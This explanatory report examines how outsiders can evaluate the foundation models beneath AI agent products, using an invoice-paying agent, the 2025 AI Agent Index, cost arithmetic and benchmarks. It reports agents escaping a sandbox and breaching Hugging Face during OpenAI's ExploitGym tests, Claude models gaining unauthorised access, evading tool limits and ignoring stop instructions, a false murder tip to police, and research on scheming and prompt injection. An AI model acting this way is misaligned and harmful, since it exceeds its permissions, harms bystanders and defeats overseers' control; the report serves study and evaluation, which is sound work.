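# Independent evaluation of the foundation models beneath AI agent products

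## What are AI agent products built on, and who can see each part?

An AI agent product is software in which an AI model plans a task and carries it out through other programs, with limited human involvement. Examples include ChatGPT Agent, which works through websites on a user's behalf, and the sales and customer-service agents that business-software companies now sell. Agents are built on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that many products use. The best-known families are OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, and Google's Gemini. Most companies that sell agents don't make their own foundation model but rent access to one from the model developer, the company that trained it. Their software sends text to the developer's servers and receives text back.

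A customer who relies on an agent therefore relies on several companies, and often none of them can see the whole product. Independent evaluation, in which an outsider tests the model or the product and reports the results, could provide some of the missing information. How much it helps depends on whether the customer can learn anything about the finished product from a result for one company's part.

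### The layers of an agent product

Sources differ in how they divide an agent into parts. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent as a foundation model coupled with an execution loop that observes, plans, calls tools, updates memory and verifies outcomes. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) lists four components: the model, a harness, tools and an environment. Anthropic uses "harness" to mean the instructions and guardrails under which the model operates. Liu's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026), a report from the United Nations University's institute in Macau, uses the word more broadly to mean all the software that mediates between the model's output and any action outside the model. This includes memory, permissions, approvals and recovery after an interruption.

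The wider sense is better for questions about testing because it includes everything the product developer (the company building the agent) writes around the model. In this sense, an agent product has five layers.

An AI agent product starts with a model, to which the model developer adds its own safeguards. Anthropic, for instance, trains its models to recognise prompt injection (text planted in material an agent reads, which the model wrongly treats as an instruction) and monitors live traffic to block attacks. A product developer rents the model and these safeguards as one service, so outsiders may find it hard to tell whether the model or a safeguard stopped a request. The next layer is the harness, which supplies instructions, tools and memory and calls the model repeatedly until the task is done. The tools are the mailboxes, databases and payment systems that the harness can operate,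 and they often belong to yet another company. The last layer is the configuration, which consists of the accounts, permissions and house rules chosen by the deployer (the business or person who puts the product to use).

### One invoice, five calls to the model

Suppose a software company rents a model and uses it in an agent it sells for processing supplier invoices. A furniture wholesaler buys the agent and connects it to its mailbox, accounting ledger and bank. The wholesaler sets two rules: the agent may pay only suppliers already in the ledger, and it must send any payment above €5,000 to a person for approval. An invoice for €1,840 then arrives from a timber merchant.

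1. The harness assembles a text containing the product developer's instructions, the wholesaler's two rules, a description of the available tools and a notice that an email has come in. It sends this text to the model developer's servers. The reply is a request to open the attachment.
2. The harness opens the attachment, adds the words of the invoice to the record and sends the whole record back. This time the reply asks for the supplier's entry in the ledger.
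3. With the ledger entry added, the model's next reply asks for the matching purchase order.
4. The order matches, and the reply is a request to pay €1,840 to the account in the ledger. The harness compares the amount with the €5,000 limit, finds it lower and instructs the bank.
5. The harness adds the bank's confirmation and calls the model one last time. The reply is a short note for the bookkeeper.

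The model had no direct contact with the bank. It produced text five times, and the harness turned four of those texts into actions. If the product developer enforces the €5,000 limit in code, the limit therefore holds whatever the model writes, whereas a limit stated only in the instructions depends on the model following it. Anthropic gives a similar example of an agent that files travel receipts, where the harness might include an instruction never to submit an expense without the user's confirmation.

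An attacker can influence the model at the second call, because from then on the merchant's words are in the same record as the wholesaler's rules. If a line on the invoice says the supplier has changed banks and payment must go to a new account, the model may act on it. Whether the payment goes through depends on more than the model. The developer's safeguards might catch the line, the payment tool might refuse any account number missing from the ledger, or the wholesaler might have asked to approve every payment to a new account.

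Afterwards, no one has a complete record of what happened. The model developer knows how it trained the model and what its safeguards do, and it handles the text of each call, but it sees the ledger and the bank only as they appear in that text. The product developer has the harness code and the logs but cannot inspect the model. The wholesaler knows where its money went. *Auditable Agents* (2026) lists as an open research problem how several parties, each with a partial trace, could reach a joint audit verdict without any of them holding the complete record.

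The split is made worse by unequal bargaining power. Pinacho-Davidson (2026) observes in *Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity* that companies building on a rented model cannot demand the scrutiny they need from its provider. Pinacho-Davidson proposes concentrating audits on the application, where harms become observable and measurable, although the scheme still starts with testing the model from outside.

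Most teams build their agents on other companies' closed models, at least among the teams researchers have reached. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams with agents in production or pilot use and surveyed the builders of 86 such systems between April and November 2025. Seventeen of the 20 teams used closed models, and ten of them named Claude or GPT. Seventy per cent relied on prompting off-the-shelf models without changing their parameters. In the survey, 59% of the agents combined more than one model. The sample leans towards the researchers' professional networks, and they warn against reading the figures as fixed estimates of prevalence.

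### Evaluation, audit and certification

People use these words loosely, so it can be unclear what a seller means by saying an agent has been "independently assessed". An evaluation measures what a model or system does. For example, an evaluator might send the invoice agent 50 invoices with planted instructions and count the wrongful payments. If there are four, the attack success rate is 8%. A model-level evaluation tests the model with no harness or a generic one. A system-level evaluation tests the model, harness, tools and safeguards together, as the customer gets them. Developers usually publish their results in a system card, a report that accompanies a model or product.

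Someone has to state a requirement before anyone can judge whether 8% is acceptable. The older vocabulary of product safety helps here. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard for these terms, defines testing as determining one or more characteristics of an object according to a procedure. Auditing means gathering information and judging it objectively against requirements set beforehand. Certification adds a formal statement by a third party that the object meets the requirements. The standard calls this a third-party attestation, and Gaia-X's *Certification* reproduces its wording.

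Carnahan and Phelps (2018) warn in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US standards institute NIST, that a standard covering a coffee pot's cord but not its heating element does not provide confidence in the pot's electrical safety. A certificate for the invoice agent that covered only how the software company stores data would also be too narrow in scope, however competent the certifier.

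The ISO/IEC standard classifies testers by their relationship to the object being tested. A first party provides the object or is the object, a second party has a user's interest in it, and a third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest. A consultant who acts on the provider's behalf and under its control still performs a first-party activity. Consumer organisations and regulators protecting consumers count as second parties because they represent users. Discussions of AI tend to use the terms more loosely, counting as a third-party evaluator anyone who belongs neither to the developer of the thing tested nor to its customer, which includes a government testing institute.

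In a layered product, the same company can be a second party for one layer and a first party for another. The software company is a second party, a buyer checking a supplier, when it tests the rented model before choosing it, and a first party when it tests its finished invoice agent. A claim of third-party testing is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what was tested, because an outside laboratory may have tested the model thoroughly without ever seeing the agent.

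### What thirty products disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, published by Staufer, Feng and colleagues in February 2026, is the fullest count of what agent developers make public. The team found 95 candidates by putting research queries to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, then checked them against existing lists. To be included, a product had to show a fair degree of autonomy, pursue complex goals, act on its surroundings through tools and adapt to new tasks. It also had to be publicly available, general-purpose and usable without programming skill, and show some sign of importance, such as 10,000 searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion. Thirty products qualified: 12 chat applications, 5 browser agents and 13 enterprise platforms.

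Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each product from documentation, websites, papers and demonstrations, and a second person reviewed every entry. The developers had four weeks to correct the drafts. Twenty-three per cent replied, but the researchers received substantive comments on only four of the 30 products.

The paper reports that nearly all the products rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, which might let evaluators focus on a handful of models. It gives no exact number, and "most" is safer than "nearly all" because the paper also says that Chinese developers, who account for five of the 30 products, run their own models. The product list on the AI Agent Index website shows that ten of the 30 come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google themselves. Nine of the enterprise platforms let the customer choose among model providers, so the product's name does not identify the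 model it uses.

Eight of the Index's 45 fields concern safety. Across the 30 products, the researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries, or 56%, compared with 17% of entries in the Index as a whole. The share was highest for enterprise platforms (66%), followed by browser agents (60%) and chat applications (44%). Twenty-five products disclosed no results from internal safety tests, while nine published capability benchmarks, so some developers chose to publish capability scores but not internal safety results.

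Only four products had a system card specific to the agent: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. One passage of the paper gives the number as two, but every other passage gives four. Staufer and colleagues documented third-party testing for three products (Claude, ChatGPT and Codex) and found no information about it for 23. They do not explain how they classed the remaining four.

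Every product named in the two groups comes from a company that trains its own models. Neither group includes products built on another company's model, and buyers of those products have the most layers to worry about.

The researchers' rule was to record evidence about the agent and to leave out tests of the underlying model unless the source put them in context. Yet even their published sample entry for Claude Code, the only product with information in all eight safety fields, cites the system card of a model, Claude Opus 4.5, for its risk evaluation, safety results and third-party testing. The card is relevant because it includes tests of agentic misuse and of tool use under attack, but its evidence is about the model, not the product. Anthropic can defend citing the card more easily than most developers could, since it also writes the harness.

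### Three products compared

Staufer and colleagues examined one product of each type more closely. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes the Comet browser, whose assistant can read and operate web pages. HubSpot sells customer-management software, and its Breeze platform lets businesses set up agents inside that software.

| | ChatGPT Agent | Perplexity Comet | HubSpot Breeze |
|---|---|---|---|
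| Model | OpenAI's own | Perplexity is not among the companies the Index describes as running their own models | OpenAI models only; selection is automatic |
| Harness | OpenAI writes it | Perplexity writes it | HubSpot runs it; customers fill in templates |
| Where it acts | A virtual computer that OpenAI hosts | The user's browser | Mainly the customer's databases and internal tools |
| Human approval | Required for sensitive steps such as checkout | No approval gates once a task has started | On by default, but background workflows can run without it |
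| Safety evidence in the Index | Agent-specific system card | Research on prompt injection; no evaluation of Comet itself | Compliance certificates; a penetration test without published results |

OpenAI controls the model and the harness and can see the setting in which the agent works, so it could test the whole chain and trace a failure to its source. Like the other companies in the comparison, it does not control the outside websites and tools its agent encounters.

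Perplexity has direct access to Comet, the browser where its agent acts, which makes it easier to find out what went wrong. But the agent reads pages written by strangers and operates at the highest level of autonomy in the Index, and security researchers reported several prompt injection weaknesses in Comet in 2025.

HubSpot's position is closest to that of the company selling the invoice agent. It can test its orchestration software but cannot foresee every way customers will use it, and customers cannot inspect the model, so neither side fully sees what the other contributes to the deployed agent. HubSpot's *Breeze Agents* page names the same three security frameworks for each agent, from the one that answers support tickets to the one that suggests blog topics, and shows no test results for any of them. A buyer therefore cannot learn from the page how often the support agent obeys an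 instruction hidden in a customer's message.

The Comet entry also shows that the Index can accurately describe the public record yet miss tests that took place. The researchers found no third-party testing of Comet as of their cut-off, 31 December 2025. But Perplexity had hired a security firm to test the browser's AI features before launch. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) disclosed in February 2026 that the work had taken place in April 2025. The researchers used "none found" only to mean that they had found no testing, and kept a separate label for confirmed absence. Other developers may also have unpublished test reports. Such tests are of little use to a customer deciding whether to rely on an agent, but a regulator would be wrong to assume that the 23 products were all untested.

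The researchers ran no tests of their own, so the Index measures disclosure and does not directly show which agents are safe. A product with eight empty fields might behave better than one with those fields filled in.

Newer figures are hard to find, and in June 2026 the AI Agent Index website still presented the 2025 edition as its latest. The previous edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), covered 67 systems at the end of 2024 and found public reports of external safety evaluation for six of them, or 9%. The 2025 edition's three in 30 is about the same share, but the earlier list included academic projects and narrower tools, so the two figures do not establish a trend. Anthropic, itself an AI company, described a similar lack of outside checks in April 2026, when it wrote that companies test their agents' resistance to prompt injection by their own methods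 and that "none are independently verified".

The Index also leaves out agents made for a single trade, because Staufer and colleagues included only general-purpose products from prominent developers. It therefore has no figures for products like the invoice agent.

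## Why should outsiders evaluate the model beneath these products?

The company that sells the invoice agent cannot look inside the model it rents, but that alone is a weak reason to bring in an outside evaluator, because the company could run its own tests over the network interface or accept the model developer's results. Supporters of outside evaluation make four further claims: a flaw in one model reaches many products, a developer that tests its own model has a conflict of interest, many people affected by agents have no contract with any of the companies, and shared tests save money. These claims don't depend on one another, and some support weaker conclusions than their supporters want.

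In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that independent auditors should verify the safety and security claims of the leading model developers, using confidential information that the developers would have to share with them. Such an audit goes well beyond testing a model.

### What product developers can test for themselves

A product developer can learn a good deal about a rented model without anyone's permission. *V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents by placing a recorder between the harness and the model's network interface. It ran 86,496 trials across 51 working combinations of 11 models and five harnesses. Each of the 212 tasks contained a trap, such as a software package that secretly sends passwords to another server when the agent installs it. A program checked the receiving server, the files or the database for damage,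 so an agent could not pass by writing a reassuring summary.

Feng and colleagues also paired every task with a harmless version, because an agent that fails to install the package would leak no passwords and so appear safe. They counted an agent's result on a trap only if it had completed the harmless version. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's own Claude Code, completed 92.0% of the harmless versions and still caused verified harm on 20.9% of the tasks that counted.

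So the objection that product developers can test what they buy is partly right. A test like this one has an advantage over a laboratory's test of the model alone, because it measures the combination of model and harness that the customer will use. The trials used more than nine billion tokens (the word fragments developers count to measure model use), which might be too many for a small company, but it could run a smaller version on its own agent.

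Testing through the interface has limits, however much a product developer spends. The developer sees how the finished model responds to the cases it thought to try, but not how the model came to respond that way. In 2026, for example, OpenAI found a trend in the training records of one of its internal models that a customer could not have seen from outside. The model's attempts to search for hidden files and probe the limits of its tools had become more common as training went on, and the training had then reinforced them.

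The developer's safeguards also make the underlying model harder to evaluate. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used the ordinary interfaces, but each company relaxed some of its external safety filters for the other, according to Anthropic. Testing with the filters on can show customers how the service behaves as sold, but it is less useful for learning what will happen when a filter fails.

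Product developers can measure the model's behaviour, so the claim that they "cannot inspect the model" is too broad. But they cannot check the account that the model's developer gives of that behaviour. According to Brundage and colleagues, public information rarely makes clear the exact conditions under which a developer ran a test, or whether the developer softened or withheld bad results.

### One flaw in many products

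Most of the products in the AI Agent Index run on three families of models, so a weakness in one family could appear in many products at once. If a model tends to obey instructions hidden in PDF files, the invoice agent built on it is vulnerable, and travel and recruitment agents from unrelated companies might be too.

How widely a model's flaw causes harm depends partly on the model. Feng and colleagues found that weaker models remained vulnerable in all the harnesses, while the choice of harness made more difference to the safety of stronger ones. This is good evidence that a weaker model's flaws carry over to the products built on it. With the strongest models, forty products may share a flaw that does damage in only some of them, which raises the question of whether safety is a property of the model at all.

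Concentration also has a benefit. When the model developer fixes a flaw, every product on the model can receive the fix, and any of the forty product developers might notice the problem. But a developer that notices it has to tell somebody. If it quietly blocks suspicious PDFs in its own harness, it protects its own customers but leaves the other thirty-nine products unchanged. An outside evaluator that publishes its findings could warn the other developers.

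### Developers checking their own models

A model developer decides which tests to run, whether a bad result should delay a release and what to publish. Bad results cost it money, so it has a reason not to look too hard for them. Brundage and colleagues think outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", given how that has gone in other industries. This conflict of interest is a reason to doubt developers' oversight, but it doesn't show that the oversight falls short. Two disclosures from 2026 provide some evidence on that question.

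In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could attack software. In the test, an agent has to break into a program and bring back a hidden string as proof. OpenAI left off some of the safeguards that protect its products to see what the models could do. Each agent worked in an isolated virtual computer with no internet access, though it could install software from an internal package store. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents used the store to exchange messages, exploited flaws in it to reach the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

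METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, sent investigators to OpenAI afterwards. Roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The agents had already worked out the hidden strings, but they continued because they wrongly believed the scoring program would check how they had obtained the strings.

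OpenAI had several chances to stop this. The dates below come from its own account, except for the 27 June alert, which is from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board |
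| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity | On-call staff traced it to the message board and let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | The agents overloaded the package store and it failed | Security staff rebuilt the store, and the tests restarted |
| 11 July | Agents ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers | None |
| 16 July | Hugging Face made the intrusion public | OpenAI had not yet connected it with its tests |
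| 19–20 July | A security alert flagged odd use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests and found the link to Hugging Face |

OpenAI also runs monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but it had not applied them to these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI's failure to use monitors it already had is a good reason for outsiders to check that it uses them in future.

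None of this proves that commercial interest was to blame, since haste, a poor handover between teams or an honest misjudgement would leave the same record. OpenAI was slow to make the connection, but it went public the day after it did, on 21 July.

An ordinary outside evaluation would not have prevented the break-in either. The model that drove it was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so an evaluator who tests models before release would never have received it. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover internal use, security and safety decisions for reasons like this. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An auditor could check whether staff follow that rule, which can't be learned by testing a model.

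The incident is also weak evidence about products. OpenAI later measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym and found that the rate can drop more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's harness and instructions. That is reassuring for ChatGPT users, but a company that writes its own harness cannot assume the same reduction. The figure also comes from OpenAI's test of its own model, and METR's investigators did not check the claims in OpenAI's account.

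Preparing for outside evaluation improved Anthropic's own search for incidents. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's public disclosure, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests and began searching its records. It looked through about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, before METR had begun its review, staff gathering transcripts to share with it came across a set that the search had missed. That set contained a fourth incident, from January (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

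Milder cases followed in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, getting around restrictions on data, using link-shortening services to escape limits on a tool, and submitting sensitive forms on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

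In the best-known case, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. It had been making up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out when it reached a page about the murder. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the model's instructions ruled out logging in or sharing personal information but not submitting forms. In another test, the instructions did not have this gap, but the same model failed to follow them. It was told to stop before the final submission and submitted several times anyway, apparently because it expected one more confirmation page.

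Anthropic found the false tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police department, whose website had marked the tip as spam, called the delay "unacceptable". This was again mainly a failure to notice, since most of the delay came before Anthropic found the tip.

The October report is evidence against the simplest form of the conflict-of-interest argument, that developers bury bad news, because Anthropic looked for embarrassing behaviour and published it. But Anthropic also decided what to search for and how serious each case was. Readers have little way to check its judgement because it withheld the names of most of the organisations and some details, partly at the organisations' request. The cases came from tests and internal use, so they do not show how often a customer's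 agent would behave this way.

Reputation and competition seem to put some pressure on model developers to act responsibly, but that pressure depends on what becomes public. In 2026, Anthropic searched its transcripts within days of its rival's disclosure, and OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold, at what it describes as significant cost. The two companies had tested each other's models the year before. But buyers cannot reward the safer model if developers do not publish comparable results, and the AI Agent Index found few safety results of any kind. Competition can also discourage such searches, since a company that searches 481 million transcripts may look worse than one that searches none. White House officials were unwilling to rely on reputation, and after Anthropic's disclosures they told AI companies that notifying those affected and fixing the problem was "not optional".

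### People outside the contract

The timber merchant who sent the €1,840 invoice never agreed to deal with an AI agent. If the agent pays the wrong account, the merchant has to wait for its money, and it has no contract with the software company or the model developer that would let it ask how either company tested its work. Others affected by agents have even less connection to these products. In July the agents took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, to look for answers there. The Philadelphia police had to deal with a made-up witness in a case where a family is waiting for news.

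A large buyer can ask for a test report before it signs a contract, but a bystander, such as a merchant, can't. Someone has to ask on the bystander's behalf, or the companies have to publish their results. This is a strong argument for making results public but a weaker one for testing the model in particular, because a merchant cares whether the finished agent pays the right account, and a test of the whole system would answer that more directly.

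Some people would hold whoever deploys the agent responsible, because the deployer's choice of permissions and approval rules often determines how much damage a mistake can do. Feng and colleagues mention a case at Replit, which sells a coding agent, where an agent working on software in development deleted data from the live database. An agent without permission to change the live database could not have done that, whatever model it ran on. If deployers had to pay for such damage, they would choose permissions more carefully and demand better evidence from their suppliers.

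The furniture wholesaler can demand evidence from the software company, but the demand may go no further, because the software company has little leverage over the developer of its model. If so, the wholesaler would be liable for a weakness that it cannot measure and only the model developer can repair. Outside evaluation would give the wholesaler evidence to use when setting its rules, though it would still be responsible for them. The 2026 incidents don't help divide the blame, because in each of them the model developer also ran the agent.

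### What shared testing saves

Suppose N products run on K models. Testing a model costs m and testing a finished product costs s. If every product developer pays for both tests, the total is N(m + s). If the developers share the model tests, each model needs testing only once and the total falls to Km + Ns, a saving of (N − K)m.

The figures below are invented for illustration. In this example, 40 products run on four models, and testing each product separately has a combined cost of €75,000 per product.

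| | Costly model test (m = €60,000, s = €15,000) | Costly product test (m = €15,000, s = €60,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone tests separately | €3,000,000 | €3,000,000 |
| Model tests shared | €840,000 | €2,460,000 |
| Saving | €2,160,000 (72%) | €540,000 (18%) |

Sharing the model tests doesn't reduce the term Ns, because each of the 40 companies still has to test its own harness, tools and permissions. If those tests make up most of the work, sharing saves little work overall.

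The formula also assumes that a shared result is as useful to each product developer as its own test would have been. If only a fraction c of the model test carries over and each company has to redo the rest, the saving becomes (cN − K)m. In the case with the costly model test, the saving falls to €960,000 if half carries over and to zero if a tenth does. The whole economic argument therefore depends on how much carries over, which is an empirical question.

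The formula also assumes that each agent uses one model and that every company would otherwise pay for its own tests. Many agents use more than one model, so separate testing would cost more than the formula allows and sharing would save more. But a small company that has to pay €60,000 to test a model will often skip the test. Sharing saves that company no money, though it provides information the company would otherwise lack.

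The formula also doesn't specify who should do the testing. The model developer could run the tests once and send the results to all its customers, which would save just as much. The savings are therefore a reason to share test results, but the case for using an outside evaluator still depends on the conflict of interest.

Repeated testing also has some value. If ten companies each have a 20% chance of finding a certain flaw, and their tests are independent, the chance that at least one finds it is 89%. A single shared test with a 60% chance of finding it would do worse. In practice, the ten companies would probably use the same public benchmarks and miss the same things, and a company that found the flaw might tell nobody. Still, a shared scheme with only one evaluator per model relies heavily on that evaluator's test.

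The worry about immature tests is most serious here, because a misleading pass would affect all 40 products. Tests of agents can go wrong in ways that even experienced developers miss. Before July, no OpenAI model had produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym. METR explains that some ExploitGym tasks were impossible, because the weakness the agent had to use could not be turned into a working attack. The 198 tasks made up 93% of those that the agents discussed on the message board. A safety test without Feng and colleagues' harmless twins could err in the other direction and reward a model for incompetence.

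Brundage and colleagues also warn that auditing could become a checkbox exercise, and that a sound conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks as the model or the software around it changes. They propose that every finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse when those conditions change. They define four levels of assurance for audits and concede that the two highest are not yet feasible, including the one at which an auditor could rule out serious deception by the developer.

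These are good reasons to be wary of safety certificates for models, but weaker reasons to oppose outside testing, since developers would otherwise rely on the same immature tests with no outside check. Buyers are less likely to misread a result like "4 wrongful payments in 50 attempts, with this version and this harness" than a pass.

### What outside access costs

The most serious objection to outside evaluation concerns security, and the 2026 incidents support it. All four break-ins that Anthropic described in September happened in tests built by one outside partner. The models ran without their usual cybersecurity safeguards. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the test environment was on the open internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*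 (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, has also reported an incident in its testing of Claude Mythos 5.

OpenAI's agents escaped from an entirely in-house test, so keeping outsiders away does not guarantee safety. But each additional laboratory that runs a capable model without safeguards is another place where someone can misconfigure a network. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one remedy, a program that watches for attempts to escape a test, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside laboratories that test models without safeguards would need an equivalent program.

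Access also takes time. METR's investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits, because their questions led to requests for more data. They used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Anthropic says its agreement with METR runs for eight weeks, which both sides can extend, and lets employees share confidential information. For a company that releases a new model every few months, eight weeks before each release would be a long delay, but an investigation after an incident need not delay a release.

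Much useful testing needs far less access than this. Feng and colleagues ran their trials over the network interface. An evaluator could use the same method to measure how often a model obeys an instruction hidden in an invoice, without seeing the model's weights or training records or asking the developer to switch off any safeguards.

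## What can tests of the model alone show?

Researchers disagree about how much a model's attack success rate reveals about a finished product such as the invoice agent, and some doubt that it makes sense to call a model safe or unsafe at all.

### Is safety a property of the model?

The best-known statement of this doubt is *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor. They argue that, with few exceptions, nobody can answer a safety question about a model without specifying the setting in which people will use it.

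Their main example is phishing. A phishing email looks like any other email that asks the reader to click a link. The harm comes from the page behind the link, which the model never sees, so a model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. They argue that the same is true of biological weapons, because most of the questions an attacker would ask concern ordinary biology. Since an attacker can always withhold the context that would reveal a harmful purpose, they conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, for example in email scanners.

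The argument is narrower than its title suggests, because it concerns deliberate misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor think it applies less strongly to accidents and prompt injection, and they make an exception for material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They still see testing models as useful for early warning of what attackers could soon do. They want outsiders to lead it, because a developer that proved its own model could hack would have to admit releasing it with that knowledge.

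The argument only partly applies to the invoice agent. The harness supplies the context, including the wholesaler's rules and the supplier's ledger entry, and a dishonest supplier can't remove it. But the model can't verify whether the timber merchant has really changed banks. An evaluator can therefore test whether a model follows instructions in an invoice, but not whether a particular payment is correct.

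Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures make sense for the model and others for the system or its use, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful. The disagreement is smaller than it looks from the titles, because O'Keefe is concerned with where to fix a problem, while Narayanan and Kapoor are mostly concerned with where anyone can judge safety. Training a model to ignore instructions in documents could help every product built on it, but testing the model would still not establish that any of those products is safe.

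Safety engineers have dealt with a similar problem in cars and aircraft. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) use "upstream" for work on a general model's abilities and safeguards, and "downstream" for the traditional analysis of a product where people use it. Their example of downstream analysis is a humanoid robot. In a care home, it has to limit its force around frail people who move unpredictably, while in a factory, the most important control may be a way to switch off its autonomy before maintenance staff come near.

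Car makers have a procedure for analysing a part before anyone knows which vehicle it will go into. The standard ISO 26262 calls such a part a "safety element out of context". McDermid and colleagues found this difficult in practice. One of them advised on an electric motor that could sit at each wheel, on the rear axle alone or in several other arrangements. Analysing every possible use was harder than analysing one actual design. A foundation model has far more possible uses than a motor.

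McDermid and colleagues suggest that upstream tests could instead supply a list of ways in which a model departs from what people intended, which each product's engineers would interpret. Chemical engineers already work through prompts such as "omission", "commission", "too much" and "other than". For the invoice agent, these would become failing to pay a genuine bill, paying one that nobody owes, paying too much and paying the wrong account. A model-level evaluation could estimate how readily the model makes each mistake, and the software company would work out the consequences. They present this as a research programme, so the method doesn't yet exist.

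### What belongs to the model and what doesn't

Of all an agent product's properties, its knowledge and dangerous capabilities depend most on the underlying model. If a model can break into a server in a simple test, a product built on it may be able to do so too. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which tracks such abilities across models, found that models could complete apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024.

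*LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey of security agents, warns that a difference between two results may come from the tools, the number of attempts or the budget rather than the model. A success in a test of the model alone therefore shows that the model has the ability, but a failure shows only that the ability did not appear under those conditions, since a better harness might bring it out.

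Evaluators also need to test a model's abilities separately from its safeguards. FAR.AI's *Mind the Mitigation Gap* explains that a model may seem safe only because it isn't capable enough to do harm, in which case the results don't show whether its safeguards would hold in a stronger successor.

Resistance to planted instructions depends partly on the model and partly on the harness. The model has to distinguish the wholesaler's rules from the merchant's words, but the harness determines how they are presented and which tools the model can reach. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) provides good evidence that the model matters. It reports a public contest in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. The agents used tools, wrote code and operated computers, and an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful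 action and concealed it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%, and the model's family and training explained them better than its general ability did.

Tendencies such as deception depend more on the situation. *SchemeArena* (2026) studies scheming, in which an AI system pursues its own goal while hiding it from the people in charge. The researchers vary the conditions and test separately whether an agent schemes voluntarily and whether it can scheme successfully when given guidance. They also examine whether agents scheme less when they know they are being monitored. A model that behaves well when it expects to be watched may behave differently in an unmonitored product. The far lower rate of break-ins that OpenAI found with ChatGPT's harness also suggests how much the surroundings matter. A test can show that a model will deceive under stated conditions, but good behaviour in a test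 is weaker evidence of how the model will behave under other conditions.

Some harms arise only when an agent is in use. A bookkeeper may stop checking payments because the agent's notes sound reliable, or a wholesaler may give the agent access to an account it doesn't need. No test of the model can measure these harms, because they depend on choices that the wholesaler and its staff have yet to make. Acceptable failure rates also depend on use. McDermid and colleagues note that traditional safety targets may allow one unsafe failure per million operations, or fewer, while tests of AI safeguards find that tens of per cent of attacks succeed. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on what a successful attack lets the attacker do.

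### b3: testing one call at a time

Resistance to planted instructions matters most for the invoice agent. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark designed to isolate the model's contribution to that resistance. The benchmark is called b3, short for "backbone breaker benchmark", where the backbone is the model inside an agent. The researchers came from the security company Lakera, the UK AI Security Institute and two universities.

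They describe an agent as a model *m* plus a set of processing functions *f*. The model takes in a context, which contains the instructions, the history so far and the descriptions of the tools, and returns a reply, a request to use a tool, or both. The functions are the harness's part of the work: *f*_in turns the user's request into the first context, *f*_proc carries out the model's requests and builds the next context, *f*_stop decides when to finish, and *f*_out prepares the final response. If C₁ is the first context and O₁ the model's first output, the agent runs like this:

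1. C₁ = *f*_in(request), and O₁ = *m*(C₁).
2. Until *f*_stop ends the run, Cₜ₊₁ = *f*_proc(Oₜ, Cₜ, t), and Oₜ₊₁ = *m*(Cₜ₊₁).
3. The response is *f*_out applied to the last output.

The harness sends the whole record with each call, so the model carries nothing over from one call to the next. An evaluator who has a copy of C₂ can therefore repeat the second call without a mailbox, a ledger or a bank. Bazinska and colleagues call such a frozen moment a threat snapshot, which consists of the context, a place to insert an attack and a rule for scoring the model's output from 0 to 1.

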